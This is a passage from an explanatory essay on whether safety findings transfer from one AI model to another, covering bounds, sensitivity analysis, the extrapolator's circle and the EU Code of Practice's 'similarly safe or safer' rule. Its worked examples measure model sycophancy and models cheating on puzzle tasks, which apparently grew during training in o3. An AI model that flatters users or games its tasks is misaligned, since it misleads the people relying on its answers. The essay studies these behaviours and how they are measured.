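Bounds give the full range of effects that the evidence allows, which keeps the assumptions visible. If a closed model flips on 15% of questions before any sycophancy training, the training can change that rate by anywhere from −15 to +85 percentage points. This range requires no assumption about the model but is too wide to be useful. Assuming that the training never increases flipping narrows the range to between −15 and 0 points, but flipping increased slightly in three of the five tested models, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

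Bounds are also useful when a developer won't disclose how it trained a model. Suppose a prompt reduces cheating by 20 points in models trained without reinforcement learning and by 8 points in models trained with it. If nothing else modifies the effect, the reduction in the developer's model is either 8 or 20 points. A buyer who thinks reinforcement learning is 70% likely could calculate an expected reduction of 11.6 points, but neither kind of model would show that effect.

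Sensitivity analysis runs the argument backwards, by calculating how strong an unmeasured modifier would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Let *p* be the share of tested models that have some feature, *p\** the share in the target population, and *d* the amount by which the feature changes the effect. If nothing else differs, moving from study to target changes the average effect by

(p* − p) × d

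Suppose a prompt lowers cheating by an average of 17 points in the tested models. A quarter of those models have a feature that may weaken the effect, and the target model certainly has it. The feature would have to weaken the effect by about 23 points (17 / 0.75) for the prompt to have no effect on the target.

Whether 23 points is reassuring depends on how much effects vary between models. The effect of Kouremetis and colleagues' severe prompt differed by 65 points between two of their models, so a modifier of that strength is plausible. Choosing a tighter limit for convenience is also risky, as Felekis and colleagues' test on streams illustrates.

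### The extrapolator's circle

The other remedies require some knowledge of the target, which raises an objection that the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks made to animal experiments in *Brute Science* (1996). To know that rats are a good model of some human disease, researchers have to know that rats and people are alike in the causes that matter. But researchers who knew that much about people would have little need to experiment on rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel later named this problem the extrapolator's circle.

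Steel himself replies, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), that partial knowledge can be enough. Researchers need to compare the mechanism in the two populations only at the stages where a difference is likely and would affect the result. One of his examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. Without giving the poison to anyone, researchers could compare how the livers of rats, mice and people process it, and judge that rats were the better guide to its effect on people.

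In transportability theory, another reply is that a transport formula requires only the distribution of the modifiers in the target, which may be much easier to get than the effect. For example, anyone can look up the age distribution of New Yorkers. But researchers still face the circle when they justify the selection diagram, because they need grounds for believing that nothing else relevant differs in New York.

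A third reply accepts the circle when an experiment on the target is cheap. Researchers should then run that experiment and use earlier studies only to sharpen the result. Suppose the sycophancy training changes a sixth model by −14 points, with a standard error of 6. Partial pooling with the earlier mean of −5 and standard deviation of 9 gives w = 81/117, or 0.69, and an estimate of about −11. The standard error falls only from 6 to 5, so the five earlier models add little once a direct measurement exists. But EGAP notes that under strong assumptions an extrapolation can be as good as, or better than, a second experiment on site.

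How well these replies work for an unreleased AI model depends on who is asking and what they want to know. If the developer wants to know whether a system prompt will reduce cheating, it can run the finished model with and without the prompt. That test answers the question without extrapolating from other models, so earlier studies are useful mainly for deciding which prompts to try.

A company that plans to buy access to the model cannot run it before release. It might follow Steel and divide the prompt's effect into stages, in which the model reads the rule, recognises that a shortcut would break it, and then obeys or disobeys. The company could check whether the developer's previous model recognises forbidden shortcuts. But models may well differ most in whether they obey, and comparing them at that stage requires the experiment the company wanted to avoid. Access to an early checkpoint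 might not solve the problem, because an effect can grow later in training, as it did in o3.

A transport formula could be worth having when a developer asks whether other pretraining data would have made its model safer. The developer knows the model's full training recipe but cannot afford to train it a second time to measure the effect directly. The difficulty is a lack of overlap, since none of the developer's small training runs is as large as the target.

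### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

European regulation contains a rule for applying safety findings from one AI model to another. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

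Under the Code, a developer can omit or reduce parts of the risk assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes, for example, that the developer need not bring in independent external evaluators. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, which could rely on this clause if it can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet.

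The Code's text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires a reference model either to have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or to have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies), affordances (such as access to tools) and safety mitigations, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, so there may be no comparable finding to transport.

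The new model then has to meet three conditions, separately for each type of risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor ones that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

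These conditions are weaker than those for direct transport. The two models can differ in risk, as long as the new one is not materially riskier. The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, though the Code gives no figure. If the reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

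The table compares the three conditions with the five groups of modifiers.

| Modifier | Treatment in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Training data | Not named |
| Post-training | Not named, though some safety mitigations are part of it |
| Size | Not named; benchmark scores stand in for it |
| Architecture | Named only among the things to know about the reference model |
| Deployment setup | Not named; affordances are missing from the list of differences |

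The Code partly covers these omissions. A developer that knows its new training data will raise the risk has "reasonable grounds" to say so, and a new tool may create a new way to cause harm. Under the Code's glossary, a comparison concerns a single version of each model, and versions may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or mitigations. But a developer that never investigated the influence of training data has no *known* difference to report. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets a different part of the Code, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk.

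In transportability terms, the rule replaces the finished model with a summary of its benchmark scores, known propensities and mitigations. This is most defensible where harm requires a rare ability. A model that cannot help design a biological weapon is fairly safe in that respect even if its refusals are unreliable. But if the reference model had more practice on questions similar to the benchmarks, the new model may seem less capable than it is.

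The summary is weaker for risks that depend on how a model behaves, because the rule in effect assumes that a mitigation works about as well in the new model as in the reference. For example, Kouremetis and colleagues' severe prompt stopped all cheating attempts in Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 but not in Claude Haiku 4.5. This illustrates how the same mitigation can work less well in a less capable model from the same developer, although these models belong to different generations and cheating on puzzles is not among the risks the Code specifies.

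Differences in deployment add to the uncertainty. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk have mostly examined standard external deployment. Other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users special access, have received less consistent attention, though they may materially change the risk.

A developer applying the rule usually has both models, so it could test whether a mitigation carries over by running each model with and without it, in the setup it plans to use, and comparing the effects. The Code's full assessment already requires tests of how well mitigations work. A short version of those tests could be a fourth condition for "similarly safe or safer" status.
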